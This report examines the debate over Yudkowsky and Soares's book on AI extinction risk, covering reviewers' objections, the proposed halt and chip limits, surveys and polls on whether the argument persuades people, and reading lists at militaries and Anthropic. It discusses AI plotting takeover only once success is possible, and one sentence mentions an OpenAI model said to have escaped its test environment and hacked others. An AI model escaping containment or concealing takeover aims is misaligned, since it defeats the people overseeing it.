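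The three founded Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI models and aims to automate the whole economy. A worldwide halt would be terrible for their business, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

Harms had already given part of the reply in September. An AI with no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting to, so it might not plot. The first AI that could succeed might also be the first to try seriously. So the authors have a reason to give little weight to good behavior now, and they didn't invent it to escape an awkward result. But a theory that predicts good behavior right up to the disaster is still very hard to refute.

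A better reply is that researchers can test much of the argument piece by piece. They can check whether training gives models the goals that developers intended, whether those goals survive in unfamiliar situations, and whether anyone can read them from a model's internal workings. Steady success on increasingly capable models would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case, and steady failure would strengthen it. The only step researchers can't test is the final one, from the last safe system to the first that could overpower humanity. Mechanize's founders and people who are sure that superintelligence will be harmless can't test that step either.

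### The quarrel over the remedy

Alexander wrote that instead of a halt, most of the field wants to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, study how AIs form goals, and decide what to do next when the danger is closer and easier to understand. He said MIRI thinks this is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Shlegeris told readers they should probably skip the last part of the book, which contains the policy proposals. He expects many chances to reduce the risk along the way, so he would put most of the effort into using them.

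Much of the argument was about computer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The draft treaty on their website sets the limit at 16. McKee found the proposal almost laughable, since companies train their best models on tens of thousands of chips. He said that he had tried to keep an open mind, but that Yudkowsky and Soares never explained how governments, corporations and billionaires would react, or why voters would keep a politician who damaged the economy. He would rather campaign for safe innovation, with five or ten modest proposals that could win allies one at a time.

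Collier wrote that mainstream safety groups expect such limits on AI chips to wreck the world economy. Harms found this baffling, because eight of those chips cost over $200,000 and few people keep them at home. He accepted that Nvidia's share price would fall, but argued that missing a future boom is different from becoming poorer. That seems right, though a crash in technology shares could hurt many people who have never bought an AI chip. His argument also doesn't address McKee's main question, which was how the politics would work.

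Collier thought the proposals showed why disagreements among people worried about AI matter. In her view, the chip limits follow from very specific beliefs, such as that other AI systems won't be able to monitor or counter a dangerous one. Someone who expects several competing AIs to become dangerous over years might reasonably spend money on monitoring them, while someone who shares MIRI's view would consider that money mostly wasted.

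The philosopher William MacAskill had called the book's proposed halt unhelpful and distracting. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) accused him of wanting humanity to rely on a single approach. MacAskill answered that this described the book better, because he favored trying many things at once. The reply also argued that even someone with doubts should see at least a 10 percent chance that the race ends in ruin. MacAskill said that the book didn't claim this, and that he knew nobody who put the risk at 10 percent and also believed that only a global moratorium could reduce it. MIRI's governance team seems to have written its proposal partly for such people.

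Piper came closest to agreeing with the authors on policy, even though she counts herself among the "unbearable centrists" they are tired of. She isn't optimistic that the world will give up the wealth expected from AI unless there is proof that superintelligence is near and uncontrollable. But she thinks it's outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. She wrote that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons program, people wouldn't spend much time wondering whether it was exaggerating its progress.

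She also reported Yudkowsky's argument against the cautious approach, which is that if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it first and run the tests afterward. He also thinks the public finds it bizarre when experts say AI may end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. The plane comparison is persuasive for anyone who puts the danger near 50 percent, but airlines can ground a plane much more easily than governments can stop an industry in several rival countries.

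### Guessing what outsiders would think

All five reviewers already knew the arguments, so they could only guess whether the book would persuade newcomers, and their guesses differed. Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience, and was surprised that nobody had written such a book earlier. Piper thought the opening chapters were unusually badly written and the second half was stronger. Alexander recommended the book but disliked the story about Sable, in which one of the key inventions struck him as a deus ex machina.

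McKee thought the talking aliens and the quick lessons on evolution would lose readers with no scientific background. In his own book, *Uncontrollable*, he had used baking cookies to explain intelligence and ordering pizza to explain alignment. He also wanted a scenario that felt less like science fiction, since too many people already see the whole subject that way. He acknowledged that he was judging a competitor's book, which he considered decent but not the best first book on AI risk. He thought his own was better.

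Shlegeris worried that if the book succeeded, Yudkowsky and Soares would become the public face of AI safety. He expected them to be less likable in unscripted interviews than in writing. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares don't know the experimental evidence well, which is partly why researchers who work with real models sometimes find them unconvincing. He would still be happy for more people to read their work.

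Insiders have underestimated Yudkowsky before. Alexander recalls that he and others gently questioned Yudkowsky's decision, about fifteen years earlier, to promote AI safety by writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Piper credits that story with creating a field of research.

A few readers closer to the target audience wrote their own reports. One posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* on LessWrong to help insiders who were wondering how outsiders were reacting. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a reader said he had long wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case, instead of more than a million words of blog posts, and had mostly found it in the book. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the disappointment of a reader who had hoped for a detailed account of how modern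 AI works and why experts fear it. People who post book reviews on these sites are not very typical of the public.

### Should allies lead with agreement?

People soon began arguing about the reviews themselves. Aella, a writer whom Zvi calls a biased source, joked that a man had written a book to warn people about an asteroid, and his fellow scientists were complaining that the asteroid was 20 percent slower than he claimed. She asked reviewers to begin by saying that they too were very worried about the asteroid.

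A LessWrong writer who reviewed the reviews made the same case at greater length. The writer had ridden a motorcycle for a year, with about a 1 in 800 risk of death, and sailed across an ocean, with a risk of perhaps 1 in 10,000, but nearly everyone the writer knew in AI put the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 20. The writer argued that people who believe this should first say that the situation is insane, and then explain where they disagree. The model for this was the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China openly listed their differences but built on what they shared, because both feared the Soviet Union.

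The best argument for this, which Soares made in the comments, is that outsiders easily misunderstand experts. An expert says "I disagree", meaning that some technical plan has a better chance than the book allows, and the public hears that there is nothing to worry about. Soares asked critics with a large audience to prevent that mistake, and insisted that he didn't want anyone to keep quiet. Others were less patient, and one commenter compared the reviewers to a prisoner of war who hears that the guards will shoot everyone on Thursday and replies that Friday seems more likely.

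Those who preferred candor also had good arguments. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance of disaster may want quite different policies from someone who sees a 98 percent chance, and doesn't want the public to think they agree. One critic remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares could have chosen another title if they had wanted a broad coalition. Soares accepted that they hadn't tried to speak for everyone. Several people also wanted LessWrong to remain a place where people can say true things without weighing the political effect. One of them suggested arguing over details there and campaigning everywhere else, but another replied that people tend to post the same things in both places.

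Zvi suspected that some critics cared more about looking respectable than about the truth. He was especially hard on Zack Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Robinson had written that the evidence for imminent existential risk was "far from airtight", and that the book's confidence could lead people to overlook other serious risks. Zvi wondered whether Robinson had read the book. Harms, who works at MIRI, praised another very critical review for its good faith and said it had made him laugh several times.

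Most of the critics disputed whether the catastrophe would happen and whether the proposed way of preventing it would work, so the joke about quibbling over the asteroid's speed isn't quite fair to them. But the request for a plain statement of agreement is easy for a reviewer to meet. Collier mentioned her own worry about superintelligence in a parenthesis. So many readers misunderstood her position that she decided she had probably made a rhetorical mistake, and she explained in the comments that she does think there is an unacceptably high chance that we might all die.

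## Does the argument change the minds of people who meet it?

People who hear or read the case that AI could end humanity tend to become more worried, but usually only a little. Most of the evidence comes from talks, essays and headlines, so it bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than on their book. The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It* took place at Harvard in March 2026, when an audience answered the same questions before and after hearing Soares. Their estimates of the danger rose, but they had chosen to attend an event about the book, and many were already worried.

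### The Harvard survey

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe an evening event on March 11 that lasted about an hour. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, a point Collier had made in her review. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

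People answered an anonymous poll before and after. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. The answers are therefore estimates of existential risk, not just extinction. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterward, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who did both. The median answer among the 89 rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. This overstates the change, because the median can only move in steps of 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer the second time, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same answer.

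Their average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for growth, and rose to 96%. In a 2023 poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, while in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

The audience also started with unusually high estimates. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's starting point. The researchers weren't asked to assume that companies go unimpeded, which probably explains some of the gap but surely not all of it.

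### What "3,700 to 1" means

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in risk estimates. The calculation is short:

1. Set aside the 54 people who didn't change, which leaves 29 rises and 6 falls.
2. Suppose the event had no overall effect, so that each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall. The probability of this exact sequence of rises and falls is then 0.5³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion.
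3. Now suppose each change had a 29 in 35 chance of being a rise, the rate that fits the results best. The probability becomes (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶, or about 1 in 9 million.
4. Divide the larger probability by the smaller, and the answer is about 3,700.

The ratio slightly overstates the result, because step 3 uses a rate chosen after seeing the data. But luck is also a poor explanation under a more standard test. A fair coin tossed 35 times comes up heads 29 times or more only about once in 17,000 attempts.

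Something pushed the answers up, but we can't identify the cause from the ratio, because it would be the same if all 29 people had raised their answers to be polite. They had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped to alarm them before they saw the same question again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to be polite but doesn't remove it.

Forty people answered only the first poll, and some of them may have left unimpressed, but they probably don't cancel out the result. For that, at least 23 of the 40 would have had to lower their estimates with nobody raising theirs, and only 6 of the 89 matched people lowered theirs. The missing answers could easily have exaggerated the size of the effect, however. If nobody outside the matched group changed their mind, the average rise across the whole room was only about 3 points.

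Two other gaps in the evidence matter more for judging the book's effect. Kestin and Soares didn't follow up with the audience, so we don't know how long the change lasted. And people who would never attend such a talk might respond quite differently.

One of the study's two authors co-wrote the book, and the other moderated the event. They took their main question from earlier research and list most of these weaknesses themselves, but it would be better if someone with no stake in the result repeated the survey.

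### Did newcomers move more?

The most interesting result is how the change varied with what people said they already knew.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
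| All matched | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing at all about the subject. From the other rows, that person must have moved up.

This is roughly what one would expect if the talk was informative, because people who already know the case have little to learn from a 13-minute version, while newcomers may not have heard any of it. The result in the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates, and Kestin and Soares rightly call it tentative.

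They asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might well decide that they had known only "a little" before, and someone unmoved by it might feel more of an expert. The pattern in the table could then appear even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking about familiarity in the first poll would have settled this.

### Essays and short arguments

Scott Alexander ran a much bigger test ten years earlier on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he asked about 3,000 people to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. The four included Tim Urban's long post on superintelligence and a short summary of the views of Russell and Bostrom. That summary is the closest the experiment came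 to testing *Superintelligence*.

Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, and the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The effect of the summary of Russell and Bostrom faded most, which Alexander attributed to noise.

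Unlike the Harvard survey, Alexander's test has a comparison group and a follow-up. But the readers were his own fans, and only about 2% of them had never heard of the debate. Those with only a little familiarity moved by 0.8 points, which he didn't consider very different from 0.5. A commenter wondered whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" ran the study. Another noticed that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second, so those who came back may have been the ones who liked the subject.

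Ordinary Americans seem harder to persuade. In 2024 AI Impacts, the research group behind the big survey of AI researchers, showed about 500 people one of eleven short arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 20% raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 points.

Several details of that study are reasons for caution about polls on this subject. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people rated it the third most compelling. In a small earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. People also gave lower estimates when they clicked on ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

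The Harvard result is a bit more impressive given the effect of the counterarguments, because estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections all evening. But Soares was there to answer him, while people who read a list of objections on a web page have no author present to respond.

The argument from expert opinion did worst with the public. This surprised AI Impacts, because people often cite worried experts to justify worrying about AI. One commenter plausibly suggested that participants may have been relieved, since the argument included experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction and the average participant had started with an estimate of 24%. If that's right, a book that quotes the median AI researcher could reassure some of its readers.

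In a small pilot that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute explainer. That is hard to reconcile with the 20% in a larger study, and without a comparison group who read something else, such a figure is weak evidence of the explainer's effect.

### A "doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. In a study run between January and May 2026, they found that this wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's mind at all in one sitting, they gave a separate group of 97 people excerpts from three alarming articles about AI, including a passage that compared the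 power of AI with that of nuclear weapons.

Those 97 came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. A Bayes factor, like the Harvard likelihood ratio, measures how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. It doesn't measure how much people's opinions changed.

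The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis. This may be because people answered different questions on this topic before and after. Or alarming articles may make people dislike AI without convincing them of any particular disaster. Hou and colleagues compared the group only with its own earlier answers, so pressure to agree is a problem here too.

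### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This is partly a claim about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports the best experiments on the subject so far. They registered their hypotheses in advance, ran three studies in 2024, and randomly assigned people to see five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none.

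Reading headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. If anything, ratings of AI's capacity to cause these harms went up slightly.

The critics' best evidence comes from the second study, where people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. In the third and largest study, people who saw the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

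In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. A reader could finish *If Anyone Builds It* and stop caring about present harms such as biased hiring software, but the headlines had that effect on few people.

A weaker version of the objection survives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Money a grantmaker spends on one problem is not available for another, even if people can worry about both.

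Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong place to start. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raise more concern. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) draws on focus groups from the summer of 2026, in which people gave their reactions to messages as they listened. It recommends beginning with jobs, children and privacy, then discussing the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turning to future catastrophe. A book with "Everyone Dies" on its cover does the reverse. Focus groups aren't experiments, so the recommendation is informed advice more than evidence.

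The four studies that report an average change found modest and fairly similar shifts. The change was about 1% of the full scale in the AI Impacts study, and between 5% and 7% for Alexander's readers, the Harvard audience and Hoes and Gilardi's clearest results. The scales aren't fully comparable, and a book takes hours to read, while the material in these studies took minutes. But none of these results suggests that a typical person who meets the argument once will adopt its conclusion.

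### National polls around September 2025

Any effect of *If Anyone Builds It* on public opinion might show up in polls. The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
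| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov sample of 20,810 adults, and the rest come from samples of roughly one or two thousand. The November figure is from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs reported the one for late 2024, and both figures for 2025 are from YouGov (2025). Concern was highest a few months after ChatGPT came out, then fell, and was rising again by the summer of 2025, all before the book went on sale.

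The evidence is weaker after publication. In early 2026 YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That wording covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so it should, if anything, have drawn more concern than the earlier question. The result doesn't look like a surge, but the change in wording prevents a reliable comparison. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare.

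YouGov asked a broader question before and after the release. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll from the second week of August, 45% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. In *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), from January, 49% did. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The increase in those who answered "very negative", from 20% to 27%, is more likely to be real.

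Even that is hard to credit to the book, because the negative share had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Americans also had plenty of other reasons to think badly of AI that winter, such as the tools that "undress" photographs of real people, which the January poll went on to ask about. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a similar rise in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

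Polls of 1,100 people couldn't detect the book's effect unless it was enormous. Suppose two million American adults watched Yudkowsky or Soares in an interview, and a third of them became concerned for the first time. The share of adults who are concerned would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for these polls to detect. A poll that shows no change therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on the people who read the book.

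### What people mean when they say AI might kill everyone

The level of concern in these polls is also hard to interpret. Someone can be "concerned" about extinction because they think it likely, or because it would be terrible however unlikely it is. A poll for Yahoo in October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, found that most Americans think AI will someday destroy humanity, according to Android Central (2025). In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Since both groups are majorities, some people must belong to both. They may think an AI no smarter than people could still destroy humanity if it had access to missiles, but they probably hadn't thought about it much before the pollster asked.

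AI ranks lower when people have to choose among threats. YouGov's second August poll titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), taken a week after the first, let people name up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% included robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change.

The poll most discouraging for MIRI came out in June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, and only about 2% thought it was likely and did.

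So a good part of the public may already accept something like the book's thesis, in the casual way people agree with things in surveys. The book would still have to persuade those people to take the thesis seriously. Jain's pair of questions could detect that change, unlike a question about probability such as the one at Harvard.

### Experts, and people who join the field

A common theory among people who work on AI is that skeptics doubt the risk because they haven't read the literature. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) complains that many commentators seem completely unaware of it and says there is no excuse for not knowing the top books.

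*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts, gives some support to the idea that the argument changes minds. Of those surveyed, 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the book's point that more resources help with almost any goal. Those who knew the term were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI seek out books about it. The sample also included some professional safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work.

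In a better test of the theory, Field then gave each expert one short passage at random: Russell on alignment, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing.

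Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a passage won't change. That may be right, but only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each passage, and groups that small were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed took part. The result is consistent with that of the experts at Harvard, who were also unmoved, but neither study is strong enough to support the other much.

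Even if a book persuades very few experts, it could still matter by bringing new people into AI safety. One way to measure this is to ask researchers what drew them in and count how many name a book. That count would leave out people who didn't join, so a book that recruited fifty researchers and convinced five hundred other people that the whole subject was silly would still look successful. The count also relies on what people say influenced them, and they may name a famous book but forget an earlier influence, such as the friend who lent it to them. It would help to ask when they read the book and whether they were already worried, and to put the same questions to people who looked at the field and decided against it.

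### What a real test would need

A randomized trial of the book itself wouldn't be especially hard. Researchers would recruit members of the public willing to read a nonfiction book without knowing which one, then send half of them *If Anyone Builds It* and the other half an equally readable book on another subject. A third group could get *AI Snake Oil*, to check whether any book about AI makes people more anxious.

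The researchers would have to compare everyone who was sent each book, including those who never opened it. Comparing only those who finished would reintroduce self-selection, because people who hate an argument tend to stop reading. The researchers would place the questions about AI in the middle of a longer survey on other topics, to make its purpose hard to guess, and ask them again after six months or a year. They would ask people how likely they think extinction is, whether they support a halt, how high they rank AI among political issues, and whether they have acted on it, such as by writing to a legislator.

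The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on how many of those given the book read it. Suppose 43% of Americans would be concerned about extinction without reading the book, the same share as in June 2025, and that reading it raises this to 53%. If everyone given the book reads it, a trial with about 390 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If only half do, the difference between the groups shrinks to 5 points, and each group needs about 1,550 people. If a third of the participants also drop out before the last survey, as a third of Alexander's readers did, the trial has to start with roughly 4,700 people.

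At $20 a copy, the books would cost less than $100,000. Payments to participants would add to that, but MIRI's yearly outreach budget is many times larger, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice as many people. To avoid a conflict of interest, an outside team should run the trial and publish its plan beforehand.

MIRI and its supporters already give copies away, so a cheaper first study could allocate them by lottery whenever requests exceed supply, then survey both the winners and the losers. The entrants would all be self-selected, but chance would decide who got a copy, so comparing the two groups would show how the book affects people who want to read it.

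## Do companies and universities make these books required reading?

There is no public evidence that any company requires its staff to read *If Anyone Builds It*, including the AI companies the book criticizes. No university is known to require it for all its students. The armed forces do have compulsory reading, and the head of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) has formally recommended Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*, one of the books in this field. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a staff book club, but the club became known outside the company because of a history of the atomic bomb.

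People use "required reading" loosely. One blurb on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls it "essential reading" for policymakers, journalists, researchers and the public, but that praise doesn't oblige anyone to read it. An employer can also give away copies, host a book club or circulate the chief executive's essays without making the reading mandatory.

### Orders to read

The US Marine Corps makes reading an actual requirement. Under its *Update to the Commandant's Professional Reading List for Fiscal Year 24* (2023), Marines "shall read a minimum of five books" from the list each year. The National Defense University's *CJCS Reading List & Recommended Sections for PINNACLE Attendees* (2026) sets a similar rule for a senior officers' course. Students must complete one of four books, and everyone reads short sections from all seven books on the list. One of the four is *Ubiquity*,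 which treats large catastrophes as an inevitable feature of complex systems. Its recommended section is 22 pages long.

Even people who are ordered to read may read only a little of a book, or choose a different one. The Marine list for 2026 has 62 titles in its four main categories, by counts from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy. Someone who had to pick five could easily avoid AI. The institute's editorial director highlights one AI book, *Generative AI for Leaders*, which he values for changing how readers think about technology.

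### Recommendations

*The Chief of the Air Staff’s Reading List 2024* (RAF, 2024) includes Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* alongside books on China, quantum computing and warfare since 1945. This is the clearest case of an official body recommending one of these books, but it is weak evidence of official interest in extinction, because the book covers many other harms from AI and synthetic biology that an air force has reason to care about.

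The Modern War Institute also published a list for officers who aren't AI specialists, and it includes *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*. But one contributor compiled it from things they had found useful, and no military service adopted it.

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, recommends 30 books in the *Chief of Naval Operations Professional Reading Program*, but none of the books on AI extinction risk. The only one specifically about AI is *AI at War*, a collection on naval warfare. The risks Caudle mentions in his summary of it are those of automation in combat. A military reader can take AI seriously and still see it mainly as a weapon that an adversary might get first.

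Outside the armed forces, recommendations come mostly from people who already work on AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* lists the book first among key books for the public, just ahead of the center's own textbook. The book is also the main reading for Superintelligence 101, a six-week online introduction for people new to AI safety. The organizers, whose other courses use dozens of separate articles and videos, consider the book imperfect but fairly compelling for beginners, and they think beginners like it better than insiders do.

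This course is the closest known case to a teacher assigning *If Anyone Builds It*, but an assignment like this is weak evidence of whether the book persuades readers. The course is optional, and people who sign up for six weeks on the dangers of superintelligence are probably worried or curious before they read the book, much like the audience at Harvard.

University courses are harder to assess. Some lecturers have probably assigned Bostrom or Russell in a seminar without anyone outside the class hearing about it. A college that assigned *If Anyone Builds It* to every new student would attract more notice, so the lack of any known case is stronger evidence about university-wide requirements than about individual courses.

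### What Anthropic's staff read

Anthropic is the most interesting company here because its leaders talk openly about catastrophe and put unusual effort into a shared culture. The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* describes Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) as "essential reading" for the company's employees, but that phrase is the reporter's. The article documents that the employee book club ordered 100 copies and that Rhodes came to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to its members. It doesn't mention any requirement to read the book or any decision that anyone made differently afterward.

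A hundred copies would supply about one in 25 of the 2,500 people Anthropic employed in February 2026. Others may have borrowed a copy or already owned one, since the book is famous and forty years old. Still, this looks like a popular staff book club rather than a company-wide assignment.

The book suits the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts it among his favorites and has said he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Szilard also worked on the American bomb project. An AI company can admire someone who helped build a dangerous technology and tried to restrain its use. It would be much stranger for the company to assign a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that nobody should build superhuman AI.

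Readers don't always get the expected lesson from an author, either. The club's members read a book that Amodei, their chief executive, loves, and then heard its author, Rhodes, offer a much calmer view of AI than Amodei's. Rhodes told The Information that AI reminded him of earlier moral panics, with their "general sense that this is going to destroy the world", such as when preachers in 17th-century Britain called coal the "devil's excrement". He thinks societies slowly surround each new technology with laws and customs until they can live with it. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%.

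Amodei reaches many more of his employees directly than the book club does. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, describes a meeting every two weeks, which staff call a "Dario Vision Quest", where Amodei talks for an hour from a three- or four-page document. Amodei says a large fraction of the company attends, in person or online. He also writes to employees on Slack throughout the week.

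Someone who went to every meeting would listen to Amodei for about 26 hours a year, roughly four times the length of the audiobook of *If Anyone Builds It*. If shared texts shape what Anthropic's employees think about AI risk, his are more likely to do so than any book. But he also covers product strategy and geopolitics, and nothing in the article suggests that attendance or reading is compulsory.

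It is hard to know how much of this material concerns extinction. Heath (2026), a technology journalist, wrote that Amodei's long messages to staff almost never leak, and could find only two that had, one about seeking investors in the Middle East and the other about a dispute with the Pentagon. This secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude about assigned books. If the chief executive's long essays stay private, a manager could easily assign *Superintelligence* to one team without outsiders learning of it.

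### Agreement may come before the reading

Suppose a company hires 100 people, 80 of whom already think AI could be catastrophic, and gives them all a book arguing that it could. Afterward, 82 think so. Someone who surveyed the staff only then would find that most of them were worried and all of them had read the book, and might credit the book for their worry, even though it had changed only two minds.

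Anthropic does select people partly for their attitudes. Every candidate has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous workplace site that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. In The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic*, an engineer said a recruiter had told them that only a small percentage of applicants get through this kind of interview unscathed. For many candidates, recruiters also ask friends and former colleagues about the candidate's character.

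The selection is far from perfect. Axios notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, which can presumably teach them to sound relaxed about losing money. Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's stock-market listing made hundreds of its people millionaires, he was still urging new hires to care about more than money and to tell rival companies why they had turned them down.

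Assigned reading could have an effect at a large AI company that it couldn't have had when the company was small. Employees who joined for the mission can't become much more worried about AI risk. Those who came mainly for the pay might, and the company may hire more of them as it grows.

The people who choose the books aren't a random sample either. Admiral Caudle tells sailors that he picked books he had found useful in his own development. That is a sensible way to make a reading list, but a book's place on it then mostly reflects what he already believed. The same would be true of a chief executive who assigned *If Anyone Builds It*. If the company became more cautious, the cause might be the book, but it might also be the chief executive's orders, which staff could follow without reading it.

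### What might compulsory reading do?

Assigning a book can reach people who would never have chosen to read it, which is an advantage over selling it in bookshops. In the Harvard survey, those who said they knew little about AI risk beforehand changed their views the most. A bank or a hospital presumably employs far more such people than an AI safety course attracts.

Requiring employees to read a book doesn't make them pay attention to it. Some will skim it, ask a chatbot for a summary or resent the assignment. Others will say they agree with it because their manager does. A discussion led by that manager would be a bad way to find out what employees think, and attendance records wouldn't show it either.

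The best-known reading lists provide little evidence on this. O'Brien, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Joint Force Ready for a High-Tech, Multidomain, Evolving World?*, examined the Marine list as a proxy for what military personnel are told to know. This is useful for finding gaps in an official curriculum, but it can't show whether Marines read the books or whether those who did made different decisions.

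Extinction books also give employees less to act on than most workplace reading does. A sailor who reads *Why We Sleep*, one of Caudle's choices, can go to bed earlier that night. A hospital administrator who fully agrees with *If Anyone Builds It* has almost nothing to change at work, because the remedy it proposes is an international treaty. She could write to a legislator, but that wouldn't appear in her employer's records.

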